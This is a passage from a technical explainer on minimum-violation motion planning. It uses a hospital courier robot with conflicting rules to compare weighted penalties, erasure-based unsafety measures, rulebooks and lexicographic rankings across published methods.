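The courier should treat assignments with similar care, because it may be able to influence which tasks people give it. If it suggested a delivery through the corridor and a busy nurse agreed, it could take the agreement as evidence against Rule A. It should therefore give no weight to tasks it suggested itself when judging whether the rule is wrong.

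## Computing the plan that breaks the rules least

Suppose staff confirm that Rule A means what it says, nobody can set up a wash station, and the hospital still wants the delivery. The courier then has to break a rule, so it needs a way to compare the violations. Tumova and colleagues call this an optimal satisfaction problem. The planner maximises how well a plan satisfies the specification, instead of accepting only plans that satisfy it completely.

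*Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (2013) presents one method for safety rules, and Tůmová's *Quantitative Formal Methods for High-level Robot Path Planning* (2013) sets it out with proofs. A robot has to reach a goal, and each safety rule has a weight for how bad it is to break. For the courier, let Rule A have weight 3 and Rule B weight 5. The delivery is still compulsory.

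### The level of unsafety

Tůmová measures how badly a trace breaks a rule by asking how many entries someone would have to erase from it so that the rest obeyed the rule. For a trace r, a rule R with weight w(R), and a set E of positions in the trace, the *level of unsafety* is

λ(r, R) = w(R) · min { |E| : r without the entries in E satisfies R }.

The level is zero exactly when the trace obeys the rule. In Tůmová's example, a robot passes through regions A, D, C, E, C and B in that order. A rule with weight 1 forbids region C, and erasing both visits to C repairs the trace, so the level is 2. Another rule, with weight 3, allows D only after E. Erasing the one visit to D repairs the trace, so the level is 3.

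Tůmová also describes the measure informally, as the number of steps that violate the rule multiplied by the rule's weight. The two descriptions give the same result for a rule that only forbids a place, because the only way to fix a violation is to erase the forbidden entries. They can give different results for Rule A, because whether a clean room is forbidden depends on where the courier has been.

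| Route | Trace | Cost by violating steps | Cost by erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: D, I, K1, K2, L | nothing, ward, clean, clean, lab | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 (erase "ward") |
| Lobby: D, I, B, L | nothing, ward, lobby, lab | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 (erase "lobby") |

The courier goes through the lobby if it counts violating steps, and through the corridor if it uses the level of unsafety, because erasing the ward visit leaves a trace that complies with Rule A however many clean rooms it contains. The erasure affects only what Rule A's automaton reads, so the courier still goes to the ward and the task automaton still reads the whole trace.

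### Paid transitions

A trace with n entries has 2ⁿ sets of positions to erase, and the courier would have to repeat the calculation for every route. Tůmová avoids this by building the penalties into the automaton. For each state q and each label, she adds a transition from q back to q with penalty w(R), unless the automaton already has that loop. The original transitions have no penalty.

The penalized transitions are loops because an automaton that skips an entry stays in the same state. Taking k of these loops therefore has the same effect as erasing k entries from the trace. Tůmová proves by induction that, for any trace, the lowest total penalty of an accepting run equals the trace's level of unsafety.

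Two of the new loops matter for Rule A.

| State | Label | Free transition | Paid transition (price 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0, no contamination | ward | to a1 | stay in a0 |
| a1, contaminated | clean | to a× | stay in a1 |

The automaton is no longer deterministic, because the planner can choose whether to accept a penalty. On the corridor route, it can accept a penalty of 3 at the ward, keep the automaton in a0 and pass both clean rooms without penalty. Or it can let the automaton move to a1 and accept a penalty of 3 at each clean room. It cannot let the automaton enter a×, because all transitions from there, including the penalized ones, lead back to a×.

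*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) gives a looser definition, which no longer matches erasure because a penalty can move the automaton from any state to any other. The courier could contaminate any number of clean rooms while the automaton stayed in a×, then incur a single penalty of 3 at the laboratory to move it to a0. The slip does not affect the paper's own driving rules, because the automaton shown for them has only one state and can only loop back to it. For rules that depend on earlier events, the definition in the thesis is the better choice.

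### Searching the weighted product

The *weighted product* combines the map, the task automaton and the rule automata as before, and the weight of each move is the sum of the penalties the rule automata assign to it. The task automaton and the automata for hard rules have no transitions that allow a violation in return for a penalty, so the courier can't skip the delivery or break a hard rule by accepting one.

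Because the penalties for breaking rules add up along a path, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the plan with the lowest total penalty. Among plans that tie, Tůmová's version picks the shortest. When some rules matter more than others, it keeps a separate total for each level of importance and compares the totals for the most important rules first.

The table follows the courier's cheapest plan. It leaves out Rule B's automaton, which stays in b0 throughout.

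| Product state | Total cost | Last move |
|---|---|---|
| (D, t0, a0) | 0 | start |
| (I, t1, a0) | 3 | enter the ward and pay for Rule A |
| (K1, t1, a0) | 3 | enter K1, free |
| (K2, t1, a0) | 3 | enter K2, free |
| (L, t2, a0) | 3 | enter the laboratory, free |

Entering the lobby adds a penalty of 5, so the search reaches the laboratory before it explores any route through the lobby. In the old building, the same search would return D, I, W, L with a penalty of 0. If the task is physically possible and every rule has a positive weight, the task is blocked exactly when the lowest total penalty is above zero. A planner can therefore use one search both to detect the conflict and to find the plan that breaks the rules least.

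The search takes time proportional to N log N, where N is the total number of states and moves in the product. As with the earlier searches, the difficulty is that each additional rule can multiply N.

### What erasure does to rules with memory

If the corridor had fifty clean rooms, the courier's contaminated trip through it would still have a level of unsafety of 3, while a count of violating steps would give 150. The hospital probably cares how many rooms the courier contaminates, so minimizing the level of unsafety is likely to give the wrong route for Rule A.

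This happens because Rule A depends on past events. When an earlier event makes later ones forbidden, the planner erases either the earlier event or the later ones, whichever takes fewer erasures. Here the earlier event is a ward visit, which the task requires and no rule forbids. The result would make more sense if a violation did a fixed amount of harm per trip, for example if staff had to disinfect the whole corridor after any contamination.

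The hospital can make the search count violating steps by adding a penalized loop only where the penalty-free transition leads to the broken state. Rule A's automaton then has one useful penalized loop, for "clean" in state a1. The search chooses the lobby, with a total of 5, over the corridor, with a total of 6. The search procedure doesn't change, but Tůmová's proof no longer applies because the quantity being minimised is different. The designer must also choose the automaton's state after a violation. A loop, which keeps the automaton in the same state, is right for Rule A because a courier that has just entered a clean room is still contaminated.

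The number of steps depends on how the engineers divide up the map. If they had drawn K1 and K2 as one room, the corridor would have a penalty of 3 under either measure. Tůmová's alternative multiplies the penalty for each erased entry by the length or duration of the move into it. She notes that this suits a rule such as "do not stay in the left lane" but not "never enter the left lane", so her final version lets the designer decide for each rule whether to multiply.

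Weighting by duration doesn't fix the problem with memory. Suppose the walk from the dock to the ward takes 10 seconds and the move into each clean room takes 20. Erasing the ward visit carries a penalty of 10 × 3 = 30, while erasing both clean rooms carries a penalty of 40 × 3 = 120, so the planner would still erase the ward visit. If the hospital moved the dock further from the ward, the penalty for contaminating the corridor would rise, though the contamination would be the same.

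Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a simpler method for rules without memory, which depend only on the current state or on a single move, as Rule B does but Rule A does not. The method defines the level of unsafety as the time spent in unsafe states plus the number of unsafe moves. The planner can add these penalties directly to the map without building a product, so the search is as fast as ordinary route-finding. The method covers every rule that the organisers enforced in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars.

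Wongpiromsarn and colleagues also warn against scoring plans by *robustness*, which measures how far a robot stays from breaking a rule. A car credited for extra distance from other vehicles might leave the road to increase that distance. The level of unsafety avoids this because it gives no credit for doing more than a rule requires.

### Six cases on a road grid

Tůmová tested the method on a simulated car in a grid of 240 cells. The car could face four ways in each cell, so the map had 960 states. One rule forbade driving on the sidewalk, and a less important one forbade driving in the wrong direction. Both had weight 1. Each had a companion rule against weaving, with weight 3, which required the car to stay in its proper place for at least four steps after returning to it.

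| Obstacles | Sidewalk rules | Direction rules | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| In the right lane of two of the three northbound routes | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| One on each northbound route | 0 | 4 | 22 |
| Two routes closed, two obstacles close together on the third | 0 | 7 | 32 |
| Car can pass only by using the sidewalk | 3 | 1 | 32 |
| All roads blocked, in a different arrangement | 3 | 1 | 20 |

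In the second case, the car drove 10 units further to avoid breaking any rule. In the fourth, it stayed in the wrong lane between the two obstacles, because a brief return to the right lane would have broken the rule against weaving. In the last case, the car took a shorter route than another with the same level of unsafety, which had a length of 22.

The rule against weaving depends on earlier steps, so the choice of which steps to erase matters again. Tůmová says that one weaving manoeuvre carries a penalty of 3, 6 or 9, depending on whether the car spends one, two or three steps in the right lane. By her definition, this holds only if each of the two detours out of that lane lasts at least as long as the car's return to it between them. If one detour lasted a single step, erasing that step would repair the trace with a penalty of 3. Passing an obstacle took four steps in the third case,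 so her figures are right for detours of that length.

Each product had 24,000 states and took about 8 minutes to build. The search took 1 to 20 minutes in Matlab on an ordinary laptop. That would be far too slow for a car that has just met an obstacle.

### Continuous motion

A real car doesn't move from cell to cell, and it can't turn on the spot. Reyes Castro and colleagues extended the method to continuous motion with an algorithm called MVRRT\*, short for minimum-violation RRT\*. It builds on RRT\*, a planner that samples random states and connects them into a tree of possible routes. MVRRT\* repeats six steps:

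1. It picks a random position and heading.
2. It finds the earlier samples within a certain radius. The radius shrinks in proportion to (log n / n)^(1/d), where n is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions.
3. For each of these samples, it computes the quickest curve the car could drive to the new state, and discards the curve if it hits an obstacle.
4. It adds the matching states to the weighted product. For most rules, the price of a violation is the weight multiplied by how long the violation lasts.
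5. It links the new state to the predecessor that gives the lowest level of unsafety, and chooses the quickest if several tie.
6. It checks whether any nearby state would do better with a route through the new one, and changes the links if so.

Reyes Castro and colleagues give a convergence theorem. If xₙ is the best trajectory after n samples and x\* is the optimal one, then

Pr( lim ‖xₙ − x\*‖ = 0 as n → ∞ ) = 1,

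where the distance is the bounded variation norm, a standard way to compare two curves. Their proof, which they only sketch, covers the optimal trajectory with a chain of small overlapping balls. With enough samples, every ball contains at least one, and the car can drive from each ball to the next. The theorem doesn't say how many samples are enough.

The simulated car travelled at constant speed and had a limited turning circle. The most important rule was to stay off the sidewalk, and the next was not to cross solid centre lines. The least important class contained two rules, against driving in the wrong direction (weight 1) and crossing dotted centre lines (weight 10). Each line crossing carried a fixed penalty, however long it lasted. Where the table gives three numbers, they are the levels for these three classes.

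| Case and rules | Computing time | Level of unsafety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none | 40 s | not applicable | Shortest route, partly on the sidewalk |
| 2: sidewalk, direction | 60 s | 46.4 (direction) | Returns to its lane between two obstacles |
| 2, with the dotted-line rule added | not stated | 84.1 (direction and dotted line) | Stays in the wrong lane until it has passed both |
| 3: sidewalk, direction, dotted line | 60 s | (0, 0, 28.3) | Breaks the lower-priority rules |
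| 3, with more time | 120 s | (0, 0, 1.6) | Takes a much longer route that almost complies |
| 4: all four | 15 or 20 s | (0, 2, 48.1) | Crosses a solid line twice |
| 4, with more time | 120 or 300 s | (0, 1, 25.17) | Crosses a solid line once |

For the fourth case, the paper's text and its caption give different times. In the second case, the route that returned to the right lane between the obstacles would have scored 87.4 with the dotted-line rule applied, so staying out of that lane was only slightly better.

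Reyes Castro and colleagues present the third case as evidence that the algorithm works at any time, since it finds a usable plan early and improves it later. Acting on an early plan is risky when the rules are for safety, because a car that set off after 60 seconds would have broken the direction rule for much longer than it needed to. As with any sampling planner, failing to find a compliant route doesn't prove that there is none.

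They also ran MVRRT\* on an autonomous golf cart at the National University of Singapore. The cart detected obstacles with laser scanners and recognised lanes and sidewalks from stored maps. It planned while driving at about 10 kilometres per hour, discarded parts of the tree that it could no longer reach, and accepted a plan once further samples barely changed the plan's level of unsafety. In the trial they illustrate, the cart moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car, then returned to its own lane, although cutting through the oncoming lane would have been shorter. They report no success rate, so the trial shows that the method can run on a real vehicle but not how reliable it is.

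### Other edits, including edits to the task

Erasure is only one way to turn a forbidden trace into an acceptable one. Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile (2021), in *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications*, place an *edit system* between the map and the specification automaton. This weighted automaton translates the labels the robot produces into the labels the specification automaton reads. It can pass on a label unchanged without penalty. It can also drop a label, replace it with another, or insert one the robot never produced, with penalties set by the user.

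The planner searches the product of the map, the edit system and the specification automaton, again with an ordinary shortest-path algorithm. Tůmová's erasures correspond to a one-state edit system that can delete any label for a fixed penalty. Kamale and colleagues show that five other planning problems are also special cases, including one in which a robot misses a deadline by as little as possible.

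Supplying or replacing a label can relax the task as well as the rules. In one test, a simulated car had to visit a place called T1, but an obstacle blocked the road. The user would accept T2, T3, T4 or T5 instead, at penalties of 5, 8, 11 and 14. The car went to T2 for a total of 11 (6 for travel and 5 for the substitution). When it had to visit both T1 and T4, it skipped T1 for a penalty of 10.

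An edit system with its own memory can replace a group of labels together. For example, a car may have to spend two time units at T1 when the only part of T1 it can reach is a no-parking zone. A planner that substitutes one label at a time may have the car spend one unit at T1 and one at T2, which doesn't count as a full visit to either. Kamale and colleagues' planner can replace the whole visit, so the car spends both units at T2.

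This approach also changes the courier's result. Kamale and colleagues use one specification automaton, which reads a single edited trace for both the task and the rules. If the edit system dropped "ward", the courier's ward visit would no longer count and the task would fail, so on the corridor route it has to drop "clean" twice. With penalties of 3 for dropping "clean" and 5 for dropping "lobby", the corridor route has a total penalty of 6 and the lobby route 5, which agrees with the count of violating steps.

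The hospital could also assign a penalty to changing the task. Suppose it gives the dock a label and lets the courier return the sample there for later collection, at a penalty of 4. If penalties apply only to violations and substitutions, this plan has a lower total penalty than either the lobby or corridor plan, and the courier breaks no rule.

Adding travel costs to penalties can cause unnecessary relaxations. With the road open, the test car reached T1 at a cost of 9. If the user had set the penalty for T2 at 2 instead of 5, going to T2 would have cost 8, and the car would have skipped T1 even though it could get there. Tůmová's method avoids this because it uses distance only to choose between plans that are equally safe. A user who adds travel costs to penalties has to set each penalty higher than any saving in travel.

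Edit systems enlarge the search less than the size of the full product suggests, because many combinations are unreachable. With 453 substitution rules and a map of 22 states, the full product would have 19,932 states, but the planner built only 986. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* goes further and generates states only as the search reaches them. It favours states whose automaton is close to acceptance. This saves time and memory, but the plan may be slightly worse than the best one.

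### Paying for every violation or only once

All these methods count every violation or edit separately, whereas Kim and colleagues' Minimal Revision Problem counts each deletion only once. The difference grows with the length of the task. The table compares one delivery with two in a row, between which the courier returns to the ward by the same route. The last column counts a rule's full weight once if the courier breaks the rule at all.

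| Plan | Per violating step | Per erasure | Once per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One delivery through the corridor | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| One delivery through the lobby | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two deliveries through the corridor | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| Two deliveries through the lobby | 15 | 15 | 5 |

Penalizing every violation also makes the problem much easier to solve. Because the penalties add up along a path, the search takes time polynomial in the size of the product, while the Minimal Revision Problem is NP-complete.

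Applying each rule's penalty only once is still manageable when there are few rules to suspend. For every rule, the planner can add a yes-or-no entry to each product state, recording whether the courier has already incurred that rule's penalty, and then run an ordinary shortest-path search. For the courier's two rules, this makes the product at most four times as large.

*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* also counts whole requirements, since it realises as many objectives as possible. If Rule A were one of the objectives, a courier that contaminated fifty rooms would be penalised no more than one that contaminated a single room.

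How often to count a rule's weight depends on what the weight represents. If it represents harm that recurs in every room, such as contamination, it should be counted for each step where the courier breaks the rule. If it represents the effort of getting the rule suspended, it should be counted only once, because an official who has closed the lobby to visitors for the afternoon doesn't have to do it again for the second delivery.

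## Weighting and ranking the rules

The weights of 3 for Rule A and 5 for Rule B are assumptions, and a small change in them can change the courier's route. If each violating step adds the weight of the rule it breaks, the corridor has a penalty of 6 for two violations of Rule A, and the lobby has a penalty of 5 for one violation of Rule B, so the courier takes the lobby. If the hospital raised Rule B's weight to 7, the courier would take the corridor and contaminate both clean rooms. The hospital could avoid choosing numbers by deciding only which rule matters more.

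### Adding violations up or comparing them in order

In a *weighted sum*, the planner multiplies each rule's violations by that rule's weight and adds the results, so many small violations can outweigh a grave one. In a *lexicographic order*, the planner compares plans on the most important rule first and considers the next rule only if the plans tie. It therefore never accepts an extra violation of a higher-ranked rule to avoid violations of lower-ranked rules, however many there are.

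| Method | Lobby | Corridor | Courier's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 3 for A, 5 for B | 5 | 6 | lobby |
| Weights 3 for A, 7 for B | 7 | 6 | corridor |
| A ranked above B | A: 0, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 0 | lobby |
| B ranked above A | B: 1, A: 0 | B: 0, A: 2 | corridor |

If Rule B ranked first, the courier would contaminate fifty clean rooms to avoid one step into the lobby. That ranking would make sense if, for example, Rule B protected people's lives and the other rule protected the hospital's furniture. If both rules protect patients from infection, fifty contaminated rooms may well endanger more people than one lobby crossing, and a weighted sum is the better choice.

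### When large weights imitate a ranking

Large weights can reproduce a ranking if there is a limit to how often a plan can break the lower-ranked rule. Suppose Rule B ranks above Rule A, and no plan worth considering breaks Rule A more than M times. The weights reproduce the ranking if

w_B > M · w_A,

because one violation of Rule B then costs more than M violations of Rule A.

A finite map provides such a limit. Returning to a product state never lowers the total, so the planner can ignore plans that visit the same one twice. The new building has 36 product states in which no rule automaton is broken, so a plan without repeats has at most 35 moves. If Rule A has weight 3, those moves add at most 105 to the total, so a weight of 106 for Rule B is certain to be enough. In this building any weight above 6 would work, because the corridor adds only 6.

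The same weight of 106 for Rule B can fail elsewhere. If the corridor had 40 clean rooms, contaminating them would carry a total penalty of 120, so the courier would cross the lobby, contrary to the ranking. For any fixed weight, a long enough corridor would carry a larger penalty. If the courier delivers forever, the total is infinite on either route, so the sums can't distinguish the lobby from the corridor.

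Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that no single score can generally reproduce a lexicographic order when violations are measured on a continuous scale. Suppose the higher rule's violation can be any number x between 0 and 1, and the lower rule's is either 0 or 1. For every x, the score must give the plans (x, 0) and (x, 1) different values, which leaves a gap between them. Gaps for different x cannot overlap, because the higher rule takes priority. Each gap contains a fraction, so every x would need its own fraction, but there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

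The limit is easiest to find when each requirement is either satisfied or broken. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) gives a robot a reward for each requirement it satisfies. If n requirements are ranked from most to least important, a reward of 2^(n−i) for the i-th reproduces the ranking. Four requirements have rewards of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the first is worth more than the other three together.

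### Hard rules

The courier may never break a hard rule. If only Rule A is hard, the courier must use the lobby, and if only Rule B is hard, it must use the corridor. If both are hard, it has no permitted plan and must refuse or ask for help.

A rule at the top of a ranking is weaker than a hard rule. If builders closed the lobby, every remaining plan that completes the task would break Rule A. A courier that ranked Rule A above Rule B would still deliver through the corridor, but one that treated Rule A as a hard rule would not deliver.

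The hospital can get much of the effect of a hard rule by including the task in the ranking. If the order is Rule A, delivery, Rule B, the courier will cross the lobby to make a delivery but will never contaminate a clean room to make one. The difference between a ranking and hard rules matters when every action breaks a rule. In the mine pump example, when high water and methane occur together, two hard rules leave the controller no permitted action, while a ranking still determines whether it runs the pump.

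### Ranking only some of the rules

Weights and complete rankings both require the designer to compare every pair of rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced a more flexible scheme for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A *rulebook* is a set of rules, each with its own measure of violation, and a *preorder* that sets their priorities. In a preorder, one rule can rank above another, two rules can rank equally, or the designer can leave them incomparable. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives rules for the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of incomparable rules.

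Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less than y does. If the hospital leaves Rules A and B incomparable, neither the lobby nor the corridor is at least as good as the other. The rulebook still eliminates plans that break rules unnecessarily. For example, the route D, I, K1, I, B, L breaks both rules. The direct lobby route is better because it breaks Rule B equally often and doesn't break Rule A.

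To trade Rules A and B off against each other, a designer has to merge them into a single rule whose measure of violation is the weighted sum. If they only had equal rank, neither would take priority and the definition would not add their violations together, so the two routes would remain incomparable. Both Wongpiromsarn and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) nevertheless describe weighted sums as the case where all rules have equal rank.

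*Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) notes that rulebooks never produce circular preferences, in which x is preferred to y, y to z and z to x. However, they can leave several plans that no other plan beats, and somebody then has to choose among those plans.

The original rulebooks compare outcomes that have already happened, but a planner has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule a *risk measure* ρ, such as the average or the worst case, and a threshold γ for acceptable risk. The violation that counts is

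max{ρ(violation) − γ, 0}.

In her example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement. Avoiding a collision ranks first and staying in the lane second. Passenger comfort and helping the flow of traffic both rank below these and are incomparable with each other. The measure for a collision is the square of the car's speed on impact.

| Plan | Chance of a collision | Average violation | Worst case | Other rules broken |
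|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 | none |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | traffic flow |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep going, 1 metre out of lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | lane |

Slowing gently makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car should keep going. With a stricter limit, it should move over if a 1-metre deviation is acceptable and brake hard if it isn't. If the designer instead judges by the worst case, accepts 175 but not 225, and does not accept the deviation, the car should slow gently. The ranking is the same in all these cases, so publishing only the ranking leaves out much of what determines the car's behaviour.

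Wongpiromsarn notes that existing rulebook algorithms apply directly only if the risk measure is an average and violations add up along the route. Other work in 2026 is about using rulebooks in practice. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* covers approximate search, and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* covers real-time control of cars.

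### A ranking packed into one number

Halder and colleagues' planner, published in April 2026, uses a complete ranking. Its rules are in *signal temporal logic*, which describes quantities that vary over time, such as speed, and measures how far they are from meeting a requirement. The planner takes over when ordinary planning, and any attempt to repair the ordinary plan, have failed to find a manoeuvre that keeps every rule. It works as follows:

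1. It simulates a candidate manoeuvre and measures the size and duration of each violation.
2. It assigns each measurement to a level, with 0 for no violation.
3. It writes the levels as binary numbers, puts them side by side with the most important rule first, and reads the result as a single score.
4. It tries many random variations, shifts towards those with low scores, and repeats this with smaller and smaller variations.

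In one example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision ranks above making progress, which ranks above staying in the lane. The collision rule needs one binary digit, the progress rule three and the lane rule two, so the score is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

| Manoeuvre | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
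| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass without returning, with the most progress | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

This is the method of large weights, and it works because every rule has a highest level. The levels also stop trivial differences from deciding the outcome. A strict lexicographic order ranks violations of (3.005, 100) ahead of (3.006, 2), so a difference of 0.001 on the first rule outweighs a difference of 98 on the second. With levels, 3.005 and 3.006 would normally count as equal.

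Levels also discard information. Two plans may differ considerably on an important rule but fall at the same level, and a less important rule then decides between them. In most of the experiments, the collision rule had only the levels "kept" and "broken", so it would not favour a gentle crash over a violent one if a crash were unavoidable. Halder and colleagues note that designers can choose finer levels.

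They tested the planner on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad collection, with twelve ranked rules. They compared it with the usual *preemptive* method, which optimises one rule at a time and holds each result fixed while it optimises the next. The preemptive method found no feasible solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the rest, the two methods produced nearly identical results, but the new one took 0.38 seconds on average and the preemptive one took 4.9 seconds. The planner's search procedure also did at least as well as each of five alternatives in 74.2% to 93.1% of scenarios.

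On 10,000 simpler problems with known optimal scores, an earlier version of the search procedure scored 4.13% above the optimum on average, and the new version scored 0.26% above it. The new version is still not quite fast enough to replan at every 0.2-second step of the traffic simulations. The team has not yet tested it on a real vehicle.

Halder and colleagues propose that a safety operator or an automated verification system should approve any plan before the car deliberately violates a rule. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. Their experiments do not include the approval step. A person could hardly approve a new plan several times a second, so a moving car would need the automated check, but the courier can wait at the dock for a person's approval.

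### Missions, opponents and chance

In Tůmová and colleagues' reward scheme, the task is one more requirement that the robot may give up. Suppose the courier earns 3 for keeping Rule A, 5 for keeping Rule B and d for delivering. It earns 8 at the dock, 3 + d through the lobby and 5 + d through the corridor. If d is greater than 3, it takes the corridor however many rooms it contaminates, because it loses Rule A's reward only once.

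A single automaton with a layer for each requirement lets one search find the best plan, including for tasks that never end. A run through the automaton collects a reward when it enters a layer. Testing every combination of n requirements separately would take up to 2ⁿ searches.

Their example is a military rescue with three captured units and three vehicles. Each rescue earned a reward of 10, and each vehicle that returned safely earned 1. The best plan rescued two units and sacrificed a vehicle. Three vehicles were together worth less than one rescue, so a rescue always took priority, but eleven vehicles would have been worth more than a rescue.

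Their model has no opponent. *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) looks for a strategy that satisfies the hard requirements whatever the environment does, and satisfies the *soft* ones as well as possible. It grades each soft rule by whether the system:

- always keeps it;
- breaks it only finitely many times;
- keeps breaking it and keeps returning to it;
- eventually breaks it for good.

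These grades work for endless tasks, where adding up violations fails. But one violation and a million get the same grade if the violations eventually stop.

With n soft rules, there are 4ⁿ combinations of grades. *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* avoids checking them one by one by turning the problem into a weighted logical formula for an existing solver. In one test, a museum robot had to lead a tour and preferably stay out of the staff office, the library and, when the passage was occupied, a narrow passage. It needed a key from the office, so it had to break the office rule once. The program took about 48 minutes to find a strategy with 8 internal states, which always used the passage. With 10 states, the program found the best strategy, which alternated between the passage and the library, but it ran until the two-hour limit.

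The method selects this compromise by default because it ranks partly satisfying every soft rule above fully satisfying only some. Users can reverse that ranking. A later version, *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), also lets them specify how each soft rule may be relaxed.

When chance affects the outcome, a planner can minimise average dissatisfaction. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) lets users list acceptable alternatives in order of preference. If there are m alternatives, the k-th has a dissatisfaction score of k/(m + 1), and failure has a score of 1. For example, if the hospital prefers a delivery that breaks no rule, then one through the lobby, then one through the corridor, the scores are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

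In the building where the door to the wash station is permanently locked with probability 0.2, going straight to the lobby scores 0.5. Trying the door first and using the lobby only if it is locked scores

0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3,

so the courier tries the door.

But averaging turns a ranking back into weights. The courier would also accept a 40% risk of ending up in the corridor for a 60% chance of a delivery that breaks no rule, because this gamble scores 0.45, which is better than the 0.5 for a certain lobby delivery. The formula treats the hospital's alternatives as equally far apart, which the hospital never specified.

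### What the agent owes after a violation

Breaking a rule can create a new duty, which philosophers and legal theorists call a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. For example, if the courier contaminates the corridor, it should report the rooms for cleaning. Rule A's automaton can't express this duty because it has no further requirements after reaching its broken state. The hospital can add a rule that forbids the courier from starting another errand until it has reported the contamination.

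In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) build such duties into a robot's planner using *defeasible deontic logic*, which represents obligations, permissions and exceptions. The expression b₁ ⊗ b₂ means that b₁ is obligatory and that b₂ becomes obligatory if the agent violates b₁. In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a nine-cell grid and must usually keep it out of the centre. If the cube is in the centre anyway, the arm must push it to the nearest legal cell.

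The experiment compared three ways of treating the law, with 400 runs each. The first planner ignored it. The second added a penalty for each predicted violation, equal to half a cell's width of progress. The third discarded every action that it predicted would break the law.

| Treatment of violations | Cube reached the goal | Cube stayed out of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 99.8% | 11.3% |
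| Penalise them | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discard them | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The third planner treated the law as a hard rule but often broke it because its estimates of where the cube was or would go were wrong. Compliance rose from 64.7% to 93% with exact positions from the simulator, and to 88.7% with a 4-centimetre margin around the forbidden area.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the law during each run. This left the cube in the centre illegally in 152 of 400 runs, and in 114 of those the duty to leave made it move out by the next step. In the main experiment, however, this duty took effect 129 times for the third planner, and 68 of those were false alarms because the cube was not in the centre. A courier that made similar errors could close a corridor for cleaning without having contaminated it. It should therefore confirm the violation where it can, without delaying an urgent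 warning.

The planner should take these duties into account before it chooses a violation. If staff must disinfect every contaminated room, the weight of Rule A should include that work.

### Where the weights come from

All these planners use weights or a ranking set in advance. Halder and colleagues warn that suitable weights vary greatly between situations and that people easily misinterpret the weights. Rankings need less tuning, but the planner by Halder and colleagues still requires a designer to set the range of violations that the levels cover.

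A regulator could supply the ranking. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a designer could base planning on a regulator's rulebook for judging past behaviour, adding risk measures and thresholds. Priorities may depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, arranges rules in groups whose order can change. An ambulance on duty, for example, may put progress above the rules of the road and drive against traffic. A hospital that allowed similar exceptions would need a reliable way to confirm that a delivery was an emergency.

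People can also reveal how they weight the rules by choosing between plans. The lobby plan has the lower total whenever Rule B's weight is less than twice Rule A's, so the hospital may only have to decide whether one lobby crossing is worse than two contaminated rooms.

Rule A raises a further difficulty because the courier learned it from judgements that trips were safe or unsafe, which show what the rule forbids but not how serious a violation is. Demonstrations can provide a lower limit on the seriousness. If an expert going from the ward to K2 makes the one-move detour through the wash station because of Rule A, keeping the rule is worth at least one extra move, and possibly far more.

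The courier's confidence in a rule is separate from the rule's weight. Suppose staff had not confirmed Rule A, but the hospital had said its weight should be 3 if the rule was right. If the courier were 90% confident in the rule, the expected penalty for the corridor would be 0.90 × 6 = 5.4, and the courier would choose the lobby, at 5. At 64% confidence, the penalty for the corridor would be 0.64 × 6 = 3.84, and the courier would choose the corridor. The calculation needs both numbers because a courier that used its confidence as the weight would treat a trivial rule it was sure of as more important than a serious one it doubted.

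Until somebody gives a learned rule a weight, leaving it incomparable with the hospital's direct rule represents the missing information better than treating it as hard. Treating it as hard may seem safer, but in the new building that would send the courier through the lobby, so a rule of unknown importance would override one that the hospital gave the courier directly. If the rules are incomparable, both routes remain candidates, and the courier can ask the hospital to choose between them before it leaves the dock.

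## Choosing among the four responses

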